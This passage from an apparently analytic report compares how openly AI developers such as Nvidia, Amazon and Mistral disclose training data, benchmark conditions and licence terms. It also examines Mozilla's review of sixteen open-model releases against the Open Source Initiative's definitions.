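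Nvidia says it developed the model from December 2025 to April 2026, but it also says that the post-training data extends to May 2026. One of these dates may be wrong, or "development" may exclude the last round of training. A tester who wants questions written after the model's training and relies on the April date could choose questions from early May that were already in the data.

Nvidia is also unusually open about its tests. It publishes the settings for its evaluations of the base model and packages the evaluation software so that it runs the same way on other machines. An outsider who gets a lower score can therefore look for the reason in the settings. As with Olmo, outsiders can also measure train-test overlap for any dataset Nvidia has published.

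Nemotron is open but did not stay near the frontier. At its launch, it was the highest-scoring American open-weight model on a general index of ability run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Six months later, Amazon (2026) reported that it solved only 3.7% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, while Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9%. Nemotron may have worked badly with Amazon's test software, but that cannot explain the whole gap, because Nemotron also scored 3.0 on an independently run test of office automation, where Kimi scored 73.3. Nemotron was much closer on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, with 78.7 against Kimi's 89.0.

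Nvidia probably gives up less by publishing data than a company that earns its money from models. Anyone who trains on the data needs chips, and Nvidia sells them. In August, Nvidia released a smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, under the same licence, and again described the family as having open weights, training data and recipes (Nvidia, 2026).

### Amazon Ergo

Amazon did not release the weights of Nova Premier, the model scored in the index. On 1 December 2026 it released Ergo, a text-only model for programming and office tasks, with downloadable weights. According to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, the company listed licensed, proprietary, open-source and public data for the Nova models, and said it obtained data by licensing, crawling, generating text with models and paying people to write or label it. No similar list was found for Ergo.

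Ergo's architecture is easier to learn about. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports that the model has 1.1 trillion weights, of which 55 billion are active at a time, and that each layer has 256 experts. For each token, the model uses eight of these plus one that is always on. The download page lists only 598 billion "parameters", another word for weights. The difference is probably because Amazon's default files pack two weights into each byte and add a scaling number for every 32 weights. Counting the bytes and scaling numbers instead of the weights would give about 584 billion, plus any parts that Amazon left uncompressed.

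Amazon disclosed its use of computing power only in relative terms, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. It estimates that it trained Ergo 19.6 times as efficiently as Moonshot trained its earlier model Kimi K2, measured by how well each predicts unseen code. Amazon reports Ergo's loss on that code as 0.1559 per byte, against 0.1564 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Measuring loss per byte avoids the tokenizer problem that complicates OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, since a byte is the same for every model. But Ergo's lead is only 0.3%, and a different sample of code could reverse it.

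Amazon is clear about who ran each test. Its main table gives scores for 13 models on 12 benchmarks and marks the 37 of the 156 results that come from independent leaderboards. Amazon produced the rest, including ten of Ergo's 12 results.

Ergo beats every other open-weight model on all three of Amazon's internal benchmarks, which use tasks from Amazon's businesses. On the nine public benchmarks, Ergo leads on one and Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on the other eight. Ergo's public lead is narrow, with a score of 31.5 against 30.2 for GLM-5.3. Amazon ran the Ergo test itself, while the GLM-5.3 result is independent.

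Amazon considers the internal tasks its most objective measure because it kept them out of training. That protects against memorised answers, and Kimi may have seen some of the public questions. But Ergo may just as well have trained on other work from the same Amazon businesses, which would give it an advantage on similar tasks even if no test questions leaked. Deciding between these explanations would require access to both companies' training data. Outsiders also cannot run the internal tasks, so Ergo's best results are the hardest for them to check.

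### One benchmark in two announcements

Mistral, the French developer, published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 and called it the best open-weight model for coding. Mistral based the claim partly on Artificial Analysis's scores for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Amazon ran the same benchmark on some of the same models.

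| Model | Score in Mistral's announcement | Score in Amazon's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 41% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 36.9% |
| Muse Spark Open | 6% | 5.1% |
| Beam | 3% | 4.5% |

Mistral's model is one point ahead of GLM-5.3 in the first comparison and almost seven behind in the second. Mistral Large 4 has three reasoning modes, and Amazon may have used a different one than Mistral did. Amazon may also have given the models other tools or less time, or even tested the earlier preview version, which scored 28% according to Mistral. Because the weights are public, a third party could rerun the benchmark and find out which settings matter. Neither announcement gives the full test conditions alongside the score, so a customer who reads only one will not know that the ranking can change.

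Mistral also selected its competitors selectively, comparing Large 4 with Kimi K3 but not with the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 63.3% on Terminal-Bench in Amazon's runs. In Mistral's own chart of Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity index, two other open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%), score higher than Mistral's (51%), although Mistral claims a lead in defensive security in its summary.

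Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, averaged over three benchmarks that it names. This was the highest rate it measured among open models. Mistral tested the model as released, without tampering with it.

Mistral writes that it trained the model in Europe "with clear lineage from inception to release". This could mean that it kept a full record of the training data, but the claim is too general to check without a list of sources.

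### Licences that restrict use

Mistral has tried several ways to keep larger businesses paying. It released Mistral Large 3 and Small 4 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. When it released Medium 3.5 in April 2026, it switched to a "Modified MIT License" with exceptions for high-revenue companies, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5*.

The ordinary MIT licence is one of the most permissive in software. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025), used for its coding model Devstral 2, keeps most of the wording but adds a revenue clause. Nobody may use the model under the licence if their company or employer had worldwide revenue above $20 million in the preceding month, equivalent to $240 million a year. Those above the limit can ask Mistral for a commercial licence, which it may refuse, or pay to use the model on Mistral's own service.

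The limit on who may use Devstral 2 excludes far more businesses than Llama's, which applies only to companies with at least 700 million monthly users. It also covers modified versions, so a large bank is not allowed to use a copy that a small start-up has fine-tuned and released.

Read literally, the clause also affects research, because it applies to people whose employer exceeds the limit and has no exception for non-commercial work. A scientist at a university with a $1 billion annual budget or a security tester at a large consulting firm might therefore need Mistral's permission to study the model. Mistral may never enforce the clause against them, and a court might not count a university's budget as revenue. But a careful legal department could still tell its staff not to download the weights, and the people best equipped to test a model often work for large institutions.

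Mistral now marks Medium 3.5 as deprecated and recommends Large 4, which has a different licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the licence allows commercial use and further training, but anyone who wants to offer the model to others as a service, such as a small hosting company, needs a separate agreement with Mistral. A hospital could run the model for its own staff without one.

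A licence that excludes companies by revenue or forbids a line of business would probably not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. Without the exemption, Mistral would have to prepare technical documentation for regulators.

### Mozilla's review of sixteen releases

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers more open models than the table above. None of the sixteen notable releases in the report supplied the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The finding is more credible because Mozilla supports open AI and had reason to hope for a better result.

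It is less clear which definition Mozilla applied, because the Open Source Initiative maintains two. Beside the finding, Mozilla lists the ten points of the initiative's older definition for ordinary software, including free redistribution, access to source code and no discrimination against fields of endeavour. None of them mentions training data. The requirement for data comes from the separate Open Source AI Definition of October 2024. Mozilla therefore appears to have judged the data by the AI definition but printed the software one, perhaps because it used the software definition to assess licences.

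A reader who relied on the printed list could be misled, because a model with weights and running code under Apache 2.0 might seem to satisfy all ten points even if its developer disclosed nothing about the data. Mistral's revenue clause, by contrast, conflicts with the software definition regardless of what the company discloses, because the fifth point forbids discrimination against persons or groups.

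The AI definition requires developers only to describe their data, not to release the dataset. By Mozilla's count, all sixteen failed to provide even an adequate description, which is more serious than keeping the dataset private.

The finding does not apply to every open model. In the introduction to the same report, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code. That description matches Apertus, which would pass the test for data, as would Olmo. If Mozilla's count is right, neither is among the sixteen, probably because Mozilla counted only "notable" models. Its other comparisons rank models by ability, price and popularity, and the fully open models are behind on ability and probably on popularity. If Mozilla included Nemotron, the reviewers must have decided that Nvidia's account of its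 data has gaps.

The selection still reflects what many developers use. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text there in August 2026 had open weights. Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. OpenRouter covers only part of the market, but these figures suggest that a lot of work now runs on models with public weights but no public training data.

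Mozilla also published a survey in which 1,411 developers named the obstacles they face. Computing costs were the most common, at 27%, while 18% named difficulty evaluating or comparing models and 17% named insufficient documentation or learning resources. Better disclosure of tests and methods would help with the last two. None of the published answers concerned training data, so the survey doesn't measure how much developers care about it.

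### Combinations in the table

The four models with complete rows fall into three groups. Claude Fable 5.2 has closed weights, and Anthropic has published long test reports but almost no information about how it made the model. Ergo and Mistral Large 4 have open weights, a described architecture and many test scores, but we found no account of their data. Nemotron 3 Ultra has open weights, much of its data is public, and outsiders can repeat its tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's row is incomplete, but it resembles Claude's in every column we checked for both.

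No closed model in the table comes with its training data. Among the closed developers in the index, Writer came closest to releasing it. Nothing technical prevents a company from publishing the data and keeping the weights private, but it would take on the commercial and legal risks of disclosure without gaining the users and goodwill that a free model attracts.

No open-weight model in the table is also known to have a safety report as long as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. This could change once the unchecked cells are filled in, because Z.AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Meta may have published one. A developer can release open weights along with detailed safety work, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which is not in the table but came with an unusually thorough study of misuse.

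Twelve models are too few to show how common any combination is. Even if they were a random sample, a combination found in none of them could still occur in up to 22% of models, at 95% confidence (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Only four of the 12 are closed, and none of those four has published data, but by the same calculation up to 53% of closed models could have done so. The sample is also not random, since it consists of prominent models from large or well-funded companies and leaves out some of the most open models, such as Olmo, Apertus and IBM's Granite.

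IBM's record score left open whether a developer could be as forthcoming about a model much larger than Granite. Nvidia has published the weights, much of the training data and repeatable tests for a model many times Granite's size. Although Nvidia has not matched IBM's detail on every point, its example shows that extensive disclosure is possible at that scale.
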